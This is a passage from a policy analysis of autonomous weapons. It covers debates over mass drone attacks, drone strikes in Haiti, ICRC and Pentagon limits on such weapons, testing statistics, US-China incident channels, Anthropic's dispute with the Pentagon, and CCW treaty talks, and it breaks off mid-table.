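A month after the film's release, Paul Scharre, who studies the risks of autonomous weapons, called it effective propaganda but "very much science fiction" in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). According to Mind Matters (2018), he objected to the assumptions that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction and fail to keep them from terrorists, that nobody would have an effective defence, and that the terrorists would be capable of large coordinated attacks.

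Scharre thought chicken wire could stop such small drones, and he pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to jam them and shoot them down. He accepted that terrorists could build their own crude robotic weapons, and thought a ban wouldn't stop them from doing so.

In January 2018, Russell replied with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. Their reply, excerpted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), rests on the claim that a few people can launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of weapons that need no individual supervision. Someone with enough money might therefore be able to use autonomous drones to carry out a massacre that would otherwise take many gunmen. The four also noted that the Switchblade, a small drone designed to attack people, was already in mass production. However, its 60-centimetre wingspan makes it larger than the drones in the film,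 and unlike them it is flown by a person.

A Lawfare contributor agreed with them about supply. He estimated that the necessary computer, sensors and two phone cameras would fit in a package the size of a sugar cube, and that he could produce the weapons with $10 million. He also thought that people had only limited ways to defend themselves.

We can roughly test the claim about numbers. Small attack drones in Ukraine cost around $500 each, so $25 million would buy 50,000. Suppose ten terrorists can each fly four drones an hour.

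50,000 / (10 × 4) = 1,250 hours

If ten attackers had to guide each of 50,000 drones to a victim, police would find them long before they had launched most of the drones. If the drones could find victims by themselves, the ten could launch all 50,000 at once. If one in ten drones killed someone, 5,000 people would die, far fewer than half a city's population but more than died in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

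But autonomy doesn't speed up the preparations. If fitting the explosive and checking each drone takes five minutes, 50,000 drones require more than 4,000 hours of work, or about six weeks for ten people working ten hours a day. The group also has to buy or make tonnes of explosives and hide a warehouse full of drones, which gives the police many chances to notice. Ukraine's security service reportedly spent 18 months preparing its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, for which it smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries. A terrorist group would presumably find a larger attack very difficult.

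Events since 2018 support Russell on mass production. Ukraine alone now builds millions of small attack drones a year, though they are bigger than the film's drones and most still need a pilot. The evidence on defences is mixed, because nets and screens stop drones at places people know to protect, but a city can't cover every street and bus stop. Scharre still looks right to doubt that terrorists could organise an attack on the film's scale, since none has come close.

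### What armed groups and gangs use now

Armed groups have already made drones a serious danger to police and soldiers, using them one or a few at a time. In August 2025, a police helicopter came down in Amalfi, in north-western Colombia, killing at least 12 officers. The authorities blamed a drone attack by a guerrilla faction. That October, the state government of Rio de Janeiro said gang members had dropped explosives from drones onto officers during a huge police raid in the city.

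As far as anyone knows, people flew these drones, and the attackers had little reason to use autonomous ones. A gang with a few drones has enough pilots for them. It usually wants to hit a particular rival or patrol, so software that might choose someone else would be a drawback. This could change if police start to jam drones regularly, because gangs will then want terminal guidance for the same reason that Ukraine did.

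Not every armed group with access to cheap drones will use them. Gangs hold large parts of Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, and have money and weapons, but Human Rights Watch found no evidence that they were making significant use of drones, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. Forces on the government's side have used drones against the gangs.

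### Armed drones in Haiti

Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) presents data on 141 drone operations in and around Port-au-Prince between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The operations killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly didn't belong to criminal groups. The drones were quadcopters carrying explosives, and they struck densely populated neighbourhoods.

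The operations became more frequent near the end.

| Period | Operations | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| March to July 2025 | 55 | 2.5 |
| August to October 2025 | 29 | 2.2 |
| November 2025 to 21 January 2026 | 57 | 4.9 |

(Human Rights Watch gives the total and the last two counts. The rest is arithmetic.)

On 20 September 2025 a drone exploded near a sports complex in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood, where children had gathered because the local gang was giving out presents. It killed nine children aged 3 to 12 and one other person who wasn't in the gang. The deadliest operation killed 57 people.

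Children and adults known not to be gang members make up 60 of the dead, or about 5 per cent. This is a minimum, because nobody has proved that the other 1,183 were all gang members. Even killing a gang member may be unlawful, because outside an armed conflict police may intentionally kill only when it is unavoidable to protect life. Human Rights Watch calls the strikes apparently unlawful and says that some look like deliberate extrajudicial killings.

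The UN office in Haiti attributes the strikes to a task force set up by the prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, with support from Vectus Global, a private military company. IntelliNews reports that Vectus belongs to Erik Prince, a former US Navy SEAL, and sent nearly 200 people to Haiti. It also reports that the task force operates outside the normal oversight of the national police. It is less clear who flew the drones on a given day. Amnesty International's *Haiti* called on the authorities to say who was operating them and under what legal framework.

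This is the best recent evidence for the fear that a government might not need the consent of its regular forces. The task force carried out one operation every two or three days, which a small group of pilots could manage. The pilots didn't have to enter the neighbourhoods or face the people they killed. Like the foreign recruits in Bahrain, foreign contractors are also less likely than local police to have relatives there.

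Haiti is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because there is no sign that software selected the targets. Pilots could refuse to attack and might later testify in court, and a video feed gives them at least a chance of noticing children. An autonomous drone would remove that chance, but it would also remove the risk that a pilot sees the children and attacks anyway. Haiti does suggest that a government can kill more than a thousand people with cheap drones and very few staff while still depending on human pilots. Autonomy would matter mainly if the government wanted to attack on a much larger scale, or if the pilots refused.

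The drones have also killed people on the government's own side. Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026) mentions two police officers who died in August 2025 when an explosive drone went off by accident at their base. A force that kept thousands of these drones armed and ready would have many more opportunities for such accidents.

It is uncertain whether the campaign has made Haitians safer. Armed violence of all kinds killed 4,595 people between January and October 2026, according to UN figures reproduced in Carroll's *Haiti and Civilian Protection...or Lack thereof...November 2026* (2026). In Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), the head of the UN office describes massacres in places that had been spared before, but also mentions "recently liberated areas", so the authorities have evidently regained some ground. Ground forces were also operating, and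 nobody knows how much violence there would have been without the drones.

### Protecting crowds and elected governments

Defenders of the strikes can argue that Haiti's police were losing the capital to gangs that rape and murder, and that a government still has a duty to people in neighbourhoods where it can't send officers. Similarly, autonomous weapons might let a weak but legitimate government survive an armed attack when its soldiers are too few or too frightened to defend it.

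The case for using autonomous weapons within a country is strongest for those that attack other weapons. In 2018 two drones carrying explosives blew up near a parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking, and in 2021 a drone attack hit the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. A system that automatically brought down such drones could protect a president or an opposition rally. The need to react quickly justifies automatic fire here as much as it does on a warship, but bullets or a falling live explosive could hurt people in the crowd, so designers might use nets or jamming instead. A system that could only attack drones would also be of little use to a ruler who wanted to shoot protesters.

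Machines that attack people are much harder to justify in this way. In theory, engineers could build robot guards that obeyed the constitution and refused to assist coups, as Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to do. Such guards couldn't be bribed or threatened, which would be an advantage in a country where the palace guard has overthrown two presidents. Arkin hopes robots could also hold fire when a frightened young policeman would shoot.

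But when a president and a parliament each claim that the other has broken the constitution, somebody has to decide what it requires. Whoever can update the guards' software can make that decision, and no soldiers would be left to disagree. Guards that stop a colonel from overthrowing an elected president will also stop a crowd from removing a president who has cancelled the next election. In Haiti, the prime minister whose task force ran the strikes had been appointed by a transitional council, not elected.

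### What the public thinks of these weapons

Most people say they oppose autonomous weapons. The Next Web (2018) cites a survey in which more than 67 per cent wanted an international ban, 85 per cent opposed using the weapons for attack, and 60 per cent would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon than an autonomous one. The numbers appear to come from a 2015 online poll by the Open Roboethics initiative. People chose whether to take part, so the poll probably attracted those with strong views. A broader Ipsos survey of 28 countries at the end of 2020, paid for by a group campaigning for a ban, found a similar level of opposition, with 61 per cent against the weapons and 21 per cent in favour.

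Public support for autonomous weapons depends a good deal on what people are told. In two survey experiments on the American public, Michael Horowitz found that people became much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect US forces, and more supportive of developing them when other countries or armed groups might do so (*Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, 2016). Many people who oppose the weapons in the abstract might therefore accept them during a war.

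Horowitz's participants were thinking about their own soldiers abroad. People might respond differently to weapons that protect police from protesters at home, because some of them might join such a protest or know someone who would. A government could still try to win support by calling the protesters terrorists or saying the weapons save officers' lives, but nobody seems to have tested how well that would work.

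Opposition to the weapons themselves has so far been peaceful. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew the contract. Autonomous weapons are not known to have caused or put down any riot, uprising or coup, but that isn't very reassuring, because no government is known to have used them against its own population yet.

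## Limits that could keep the use of autonomous weapons under control

A ruler who wants to fire on protesters will ignore a rule against it. Limits on autonomous weapons are more useful to a government that wants to keep its weapons under control but might fail, for instance because software misidentifies a lorry as a rocket launcher.

The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict, and those designed or used to target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the duration and area of use, the number of attacks and the situations in which armed forces may use them. Users would also have to be able to supervise and deactivate these weapons, as far as feasible.

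The Department of Defense's 2023 directive sets some similar limits. Weapons must complete their attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must break off or get more input from the operator. The directive makes the weapon keep to the commander's plan, while the ICRC would also restrict the plan itself. A commander who wanted drones to search for and attack targets across a whole province for two days could still satisfy this part of the directive.

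In his notes on the directive, published by CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre points out that the limit on area is new and that the 2012 version mentioned only time. Testing and training previously had to "ensure" that weapons behaved as required, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement, but it is also more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle.

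### Twenty munitions in a valley

Suppose a brigade launches 20 munitions into a wooded valley. Each can explode only once, and their software lets them attack only vehicles, within an area of 10 square kilometres, for 30 minutes. The valley contains 12 enemy vehicles and, unknown to the brigade, 40 civilian ones.

The limit on the type of target is meant to stop the munitions from attacking the wrong kind of object. It works only as well as the software that classifies what the camera sees. Suppose the software normally mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for enemy ones. The table shows how many wrong attacks to expect if no two munitions hit the same object, and what happens if the brigade launches 200 munitions instead.

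| State of the filter | Wrong attacks with 20 munitions | Wrong attacks with 200 munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally | about 1 | about 1 |
| Accepts every vehicle | about 15 | 40 |
| Accepts any warm object | up to 20 | up to 200 |

The extra munitions make no difference when the filter works, because they find nothing to attack and run out of time. If the filter fails, the harm depends largely on how many were launched. The cap of 20 attacks is the best protection against a fault that all the munitions share, because it depends only on the number of munitions the soldiers launched and holds even if all the software is wrong.

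But the brigade's cap on attacks doesn't cap deaths, because one of the 40 civilian vehicles may be a full bus. The cap also does little to prevent escalation if a single wrong attack could start a war.

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as warships and radars, so a "vehicles only" rule would be too loose. An ordinary lorry becomes a lawful target only because of how an army uses it, and its shape or heat can't show that. The ICRC would also allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, so the 40 vehicles would rule out the whole attack. This second limit is a useful backup for the filter, because even a filter that accepts every vehicle won't harm civilians if there are none in the valley. But the brigade has to know that the valley is empty of civilians, and in this case it didn't know.

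The limit on area keeps the munitions away from places the commander hasn't assessed, such as a village in the next valley or a radar across a border. This limit depends on each munition calculating its position correctly. A munition that flies at 100 km/h for 30 minutes can travel 50 kilometres, so if the enemy fed it false satellite signals, it could in principle strike anywhere in an area of nearly 8,000 square kilometres, about 800 times the size intended. Designers can reduce that area by using a smaller battery, which limits the munition's range even when the signals are false.

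A time limit reduces the risk that the situation changes after launch. Scouts who have just looked at the valley can tell the commander a fair amount about the next half hour but much less about the afternoon, when a school bus may come through. The effects of area and time also multiply, so a weapon that covers ten times the area for ten times as long exposes roughly a hundred times as many passers-by to the filter's mistakes. The ICRC's earlier statement *Autonomous weapons* explained that limits on duration, area and scale help people exercise judgement over a specific attack.

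Self-deactivation is meant to stop munitions from remaining dangerous after they are no longer needed. For example, one that lands in a field without exploding could still go off when a farmer drives past. If users can't switch a weapon off remotely, the ICRC wants it to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it if this fails. Governments have accepted similar rules for mines since 1907, when a treaty required unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour of their users losing control of them.

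A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set failure limits for anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If one in ten does fail to destroy itself, a backup has to disable 99 of every 100 of those mines to meet the second limit. A battery that runs down is a good backup because it needs no software.

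Recall is the only one of these limits that lets a supervisor respond to something nobody foresaw, such as a ceasefire or a fault that shows up in the first attack. If the 20 munitions strike at even intervals, one every 90 seconds, a supervisor who recalls them three minutes after the first wrong hit stops all but two of the remaining attacks. If they all strike in the first minute, that recall comes too late to stop any of them.

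Requiring human approval for certain acts is a way to avoid escalation without slowing every attack. The munitions might attack tanks in the valley by themselves but need approval before hitting a radar, leaving the area or returning fire at a ship. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require approval for specific acts. The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A Pentagon official quoted by NDTV promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but the promise doesn't specify which decisions are critical.

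Approval works better if requests are rare. One operator approving all 20 attacks would have 90 seconds for each if the requests were evenly spaced, but only six seconds if the munitions detected a column together and all sent requests within two minutes. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that designers may have to make weapons operate at human speed to avoid such short decision times. It also describes a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Swedish research institute SIPRI, which concluded that armed forces need to combine different types of control.

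### What the limits cost in battle

The same limits can make the attack fail when the enemy jams signals or the targets drive away.

| Limit | If the enemy jams signals | If the target moves |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Little cost, since the filter runs on board | Munition must hold fire if the target mixes with civilian traffic |
| Area | Munition that loses its position has to give up | Target escapes by leaving the area |
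| Duration | No direct cost | Target can hide until time runs out |
| Number | Jamming losses use up the 20 | Misses use up the 20 |
| Self-deactivation | No direct cost, since it needs no link | Munition may shut down just before the target reappears |
| Recall | Order may not arrive | Little cost |
| Human approval | Munition gets no answer and holds fire | Target may be gone before the answer comes |

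Moving targets are the bigger problem for the limit on area. A lorry driving at 40 km/h could be 20 kilometres away after half an hour. To be sure the area still contained the lorry, the commander would have to enlarge it from 10 square kilometres to more than 1,250. A small area therefore suits dug-in guns and parked launchers much better than a moving convoy.

Designers also have to decide whether a munition that loses contact attacks or breaks off. The directive gives two options, breaking off or asking the operator, but only breaking off is possible when nobody can answer. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact, but the 2023 version has no such sentence.

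Commanders may respond to a cautious design by launching more munitions. If jamming makes 60 per cent of them break off their attacks, a brigade has to launch 50 to get 20 through. If the jammer breaks down that day and the filter is faulty, all 50 could attack the wrong targets.

The ICRC would allow weapons that nobody can supervise, provided that they destroy or neutralise themselves. In a heavily jammed valley, control would then depend on limits that work without a communications link, which are a small number of munitions, a small battery and an area without civilians. These limits would prevent some useful attacks, and a commander losing a battle might well find that unacceptable.

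### How many tests a claim of safety needs

Tests can show whether the filter can be trusted. If the manufacturer claims that the filter picks a wrong target in fewer than one attack in 1,000, the army can check this with trials. A filter with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n independent trials. By convention, testers accept the claim after an error-free series of trials if a filter with an error rate of one in 1,000 or worse would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of making no errors.

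(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ≈ 3 / p

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

| Claimed error rate | Trials needed, all without an error |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single error in the trials raises the number of trials needed for the 1-in-1,000 claim from about 3,000 to about 4,740. Using up 3,000 drones would cost $105 million at $35,000 each, the price of the American LUCAS. Testers can save most of this by flying the same drone repeatedly without a warhead or by running the software on recorded video. But 3,000 flights over the same ten vehicles mostly show how the software handles those ten, so they don't count as 3,000 independent trials.

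The calculation also assumes that combat resembles the tests. Suppose the munition's error rate is 1 in 1,000 in clear weather, when all the trials took place, but 1 in 20 in fog. If a tenth of its attacks in war happen in fog, the overall rate is about 1 in 170, almost six times the rate the army thinks it has shown. Testers can include fog, but the ICRC considers autonomous weapons "inherently less reliable" in war than in peacetime, largely because of what the enemy does to them.

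An enemy may look for errors that no ordinary trial would produce. If it finds one, it can trigger that error whenever it wants, even if the error would occur only once in a million ordinary attacks. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) warns in a letter that adversaries could deliberately provoke friendly fire or civilian deaths, because such an incident might lead an ally to restrict American use of its bases.

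The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" and makes a senior official responsible for setting minimum standards of reliability. Its directive sets no maximum error rate. It also requires that engineers be able to reprogram weapons quickly, and that they retest changed software to make sure safety features still work. Both requirements are sensible, but they conflict. A company that changes its targeting software every month to keep up with enemy decoys can't rely on all of last month's 3,000 trials, and it is unlikely to have time for 3,000 more.

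Trials are still worthwhile because they can show that a weapon isn't ready for war, for example if it fails 5 times in 100 on a quiet test range. A clean record is much weaker evidence that a weapon is ready.

### Shooting down missiles and hunting people

A warship's automatic gun is much easier to keep within limits than a drone that roams in search of people. An anti-ship missile approaches at hundreds of metres per second, and hardly any civilian object does, so even a crude filter based on speed and direction works well. The gun's shells reach only a few kilometres. The crew can usually see what else is nearby and can warn other ships to stay away. The gun's supervisor is on board and connected to it by cable, so the enemy can't cut the link with a radio jammer.

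The roaming drone has none of these advantages. Soldiers and civilians have the same shape and body heat, and software may not recognise a surrender, as Arkin's critics pointed out. The drone's surroundings change as it flies, and its supervisor may be many kilometres away. Its testers would need examples of the many ways people surrender, flee or lie wounded, and these are much harder to stage than a missile's flight path.

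Restricting an autonomous weapon to a fixed area does not necessarily make its targets easy to identify. A gun that fired automatically at anyone crossing a fenced border strip would operate in a tightly limited area, but it would still have to recognise a deserter who wanted to surrender.

The Department of Defense's directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases or crewed ships against fast or massed attacks and fire only at objects, not people. It also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which considerably loosens the idea of confining these weapons to a fixed area. A drone boat defending itself may shoot down whatever approaches it a few kilometres off a rival's coast, where the rival's aircraft have good reason to approach.

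An autonomous weapon is easy to keep within limits when civilians and friendly forces are unlikely to come within its range, but a defensive weapon doesn't necessarily meet that condition. In 2003, Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen, although the batteries were defensive, supervised and aimed mostly at missiles. Their missiles reached far into airspace that thousands of coalition aircraft were using.

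### Stopping an accident from growing into a war

Even under the tightest limits, an autonomous weapon will eventually hit the wrong target. During the 2010 flash crash, an exchange paused trading for everybody. Rival armies have no equivalent institution, so governments have to arrange other ways to slow escalation.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modelled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after a series of collisions and near-collisions. The two navies agreed to keep their ships at a safe distance, not to simulate attacks on each other, and to meet every year to discuss what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters didn't stop altogether. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in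 the Black Sea, but nobody opened fire.

A similar agreement for autonomous craft could settle how they should behave near another country's forces and whom to contact when one misbehaves. It would be easier to verify than a treaty on weapons software, because a captain can see whether a drone boat keeps its distance without inspecting its code. No governments are publicly known to have signed such an agreement. American and Chinese warships have had a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea since 2014, but its drafters had crewed ships in mind.

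Horowitz and Scharre also discussed marking autonomous craft and keeping them out of agreed areas. Governments already announce danger zones for mines and live firing, and ships and aircraft routinely avoid them. No such zones for autonomous weapons are known to exist between rival powers. Announcing a zone warns others where shooting is likely, but it doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. In 1982 Britain declared an exclusion zone around the Falkland Islands and then sank an Argentine cruiser outside it. Marking a craft as uncrewed might invite attacks, since an enemy would know that attacking it wouldn't kill anyone.

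Hotlines have the longest record of use. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending towards the ship were only going to investigate. A government would need to send a similar message after an autonomous weapon went wrong, because the response to an accident can look like preparation for an attack.

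A hotline doesn't help if nobody answers, or if the side that answers disowns the attackers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had been connected by a telephone link since 2008. In Syria in February 2018, American officers called their Russian counterparts while a force that included Russian mercenaries was attacking an American position. The Russians replied that the attackers weren't theirs, and American aircraft and artillery killed dozens of the attackers. A government could disown a drone even more easily than it could disown mercenaries.

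The clearest pledge on human control concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. However, neither side can use the statement during a crisis or check whether the other is keeping to it.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments, except that the White House called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed to hold regular talks, with the next round due by November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing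 need a habit of talking before the first emergency, and the unanswered call of 2023 supports their argument.

By mid-November the two governments were still working out the details. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked how they would define an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel. An accidental attack by a drone boat might be handled through this channel, the defence ministries' line or both, and officers shouldn't have to work out which during the attack. Much of the public discussion has concerned civilian AI agents that break into computers rather than weapons.

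Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, add that the American government may have little to send, because no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to it. This matters less for weapons, because the armed forces have their own records of what they launched, though they would have to be willing to share them.

After the November meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Being "involved" could mean anything from approving each attack to only switching on a swarm. No public report describes anyone using the new channel.

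If an officer has to call the other side after a mistake, limits set before launch would provide specific facts to share. After one of 20 munitions hit the wrong vehicle, the officer could say that at most 19 were left, that they should stay within a certain valley, and that their batteries would run out by half past three. The other side could check much of this by watching for half an hour. If the drones could fly for two days and attack anything resembling a vehicle, the officer could offer only an apology and assurances that the other side couldn't quickly check.

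## Whether governments will adopt and keep such limits

An officer can tell the other side that 19 munitions remain in a certain valley only if his own side set those limits before launch. Governments hesitate to set such limits because they may have to fight an enemy that has set none.

### Two governments that would both prefer restraint

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose between restraint, which keeps their weapons within tight limits, and automation, which lets the weapons attack much more freely. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for each rival, with A's number first.

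| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A automates | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Governments A and B both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. But a government that restrains itself alone gains nothing, because its weapons wait while the enemy's weapons fire. A's best choice therefore depends on q, the probability that B will restrain itself.

value of restraint = 3q

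value of automation = 2q + 1 × (1 − q) = q + 1

Restraint is better for A only if q, the probability that B will also show restraint, is above one half. If being the only slower side could mean losing the war, a payoff of 0 for that outcome is too high. With a payoff of −4 instead, A has to be more than 83 per cent sure that B will show restraint.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, and good evidence about the other side's intentions can solve it. If automating alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which A does better by automating no matter what B does. Evidence about B's intentions would then be useless unless A could also penalize cheating.

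Which of the two games governments are in probably depends on how they use the weapons. A side gains little by automating planned strikes when the other side does not. But a drone that has to cross a jammed area loses its link even if every enemy drone has a pilot, so each side has a reason to automate whatever the other does. Russia and Ukraine both face heavy jamming, and neither could easily persuade the other not to automate.

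### What outsiders can check

During the Cold War, satellites could count missile silos, but a photograph of a drone doesn't show whether it waits for a person's approval before attacking. Inspecting its code would prove little, since the owner could change the code afterwards.

Inspectors could count the drones a country keeps near a border and check how far their batteries can take them. They could also check whether the drones have antennas. A drone without one, like the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia, can't contact a person for approval during flight, though having an antenna doesn't guarantee that a drone will attack only with approval.

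In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check after an attack whether it was autonomous. For each attack, an army would record the video, the operator's order and the time, then compute a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The army would send the hash to an international body at once and keep the file secret. If another government later accused it of an autonomous attack, the army could hand over that one file, and the body could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

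Recording attacks would protect an honest government quite well against a false accusation. A dishonest government could leave some attacks unrecorded, or have a soldier press a button each time the software picked a target. The recording would show that the soldier approved the target, but not whether the soldier had thought about it.

### American policy since 2023

The United States limits itself mainly through the Pentagon's 2023 directive, which doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon. Senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, unless it is an exempt type, such as supervised base defences. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent, so the review is easiest to bypass during a war.

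In April 2026 the armed forces revised their targeting doctrine, which now anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. In June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. None of this required a vote in Congress, and a later administration could reverse it just as easily. A rival therefore can't count on such a policy lasting, even if the Pentagon follows it strictly.

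On 30 September the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page schedule that two officials issued on 30 November. They want to nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but the officials noted that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

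The command will cover uncrewed systems in general, many of which people pilot, so its name doesn't show that the Pentagon plans to take people out of attacks. But the mission officials set out is to build such systems quickly and cheaply. Thorough trials take time, and a command that must show results within a year will be tempted to cut them short.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits. Early in 2026, the Pentagon, which was already using Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks, demanded that the company allow every lawful use. Anthropic refused to permit two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to run such weapons, but he didn't object to the weapons in principle and offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

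The Pentagon's spokesman replied that it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", but that no company would dictate how the armed forces made operational decisions. By that account, the dispute was more about who could stop the Pentagon from changing its position than about what it planned to do.

On 27 February Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems. The United States attacked Iran the next day, reportedly with Claude still built into its targeting platform.

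Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they looked like illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law while it considered the case. Neither court was deciding whether autonomous weapons are acceptable.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its published terms bar the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the 2023 directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", that clause may prohibit little. A company's refusal can attract attention, but it won't delay the armed forces for long if a competitor accepts looser terms.

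### Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine

Russia is the most openly opposed to new rules. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said he saw no convincing case for any additional restriction, according to the United Nations' machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He accepted that people must control these weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. Meanwhile, Russia sends drones without antennas into Ukrainian cities.

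China's delegate told the same meeting that his country supports developing rules within the CCW. China has supported a form of ban for years, but in a 2022 paper it described the weapons it would ban as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what their users expect. Few buyers would want a weapon with all five properties, and if a weapon must have all five to be banned, an off switch is enough to make it acceptable. In 2020 a Chinese state-owned company showed a swarm of loitering munitions launching from a lorry.

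Israel built one of the earliest autonomous weapons, the Harpy, and sold it to China in the 1990s. Israel argues that existing law is sufficient to govern such weapons. Ukraine officially has no autonomous weapons, though it has reportedly tested some. It would lose more than most countries from a rule requiring drones to keep a radio link.

Some governments' positions have shifted a little. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in 2025. Russia thought it too subjective, and the United States objected that the law of armed conflict contains no such requirement. A year later all three did not block a text that calls for control and human judgement, accepting them as a way of complying with that law but not as a separate duty.

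### What the experts agreed in September

That text came from the CCW's group of governmental experts, which had spent 30 meeting days over three years on "elements" of a possible instrument. The group adopted them by consensus in early September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) summarises the result. The elements describe an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, and leave out attacks in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and timing.

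Responsibility can't pass to a machine, so states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should set suitable limits on the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias.

These limits are close to the ones that would have helped the brigade with its 20 munitions. But the elements are not binding, and each government decides which limits are suitable.

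Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that in the last week of talks, Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethics, predictability or reliability. It also covers only the law of armed conflict, not international law as a whole, so it leaves out police use and most of the rules on when states may use force. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

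The ICRC's two proposed bans, on weapons with unpredictable effects and on weapons that target people, were not included either. 日本時事新聞 notes that the first had broad support.

### The November conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. On 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on them to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024.

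Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol, a treaty attached to the CCW, within a year. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding document. The table, drawn from 日本時事新聞, compares these proposals with what the conference adopted.

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
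| Another proposal before the conference | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
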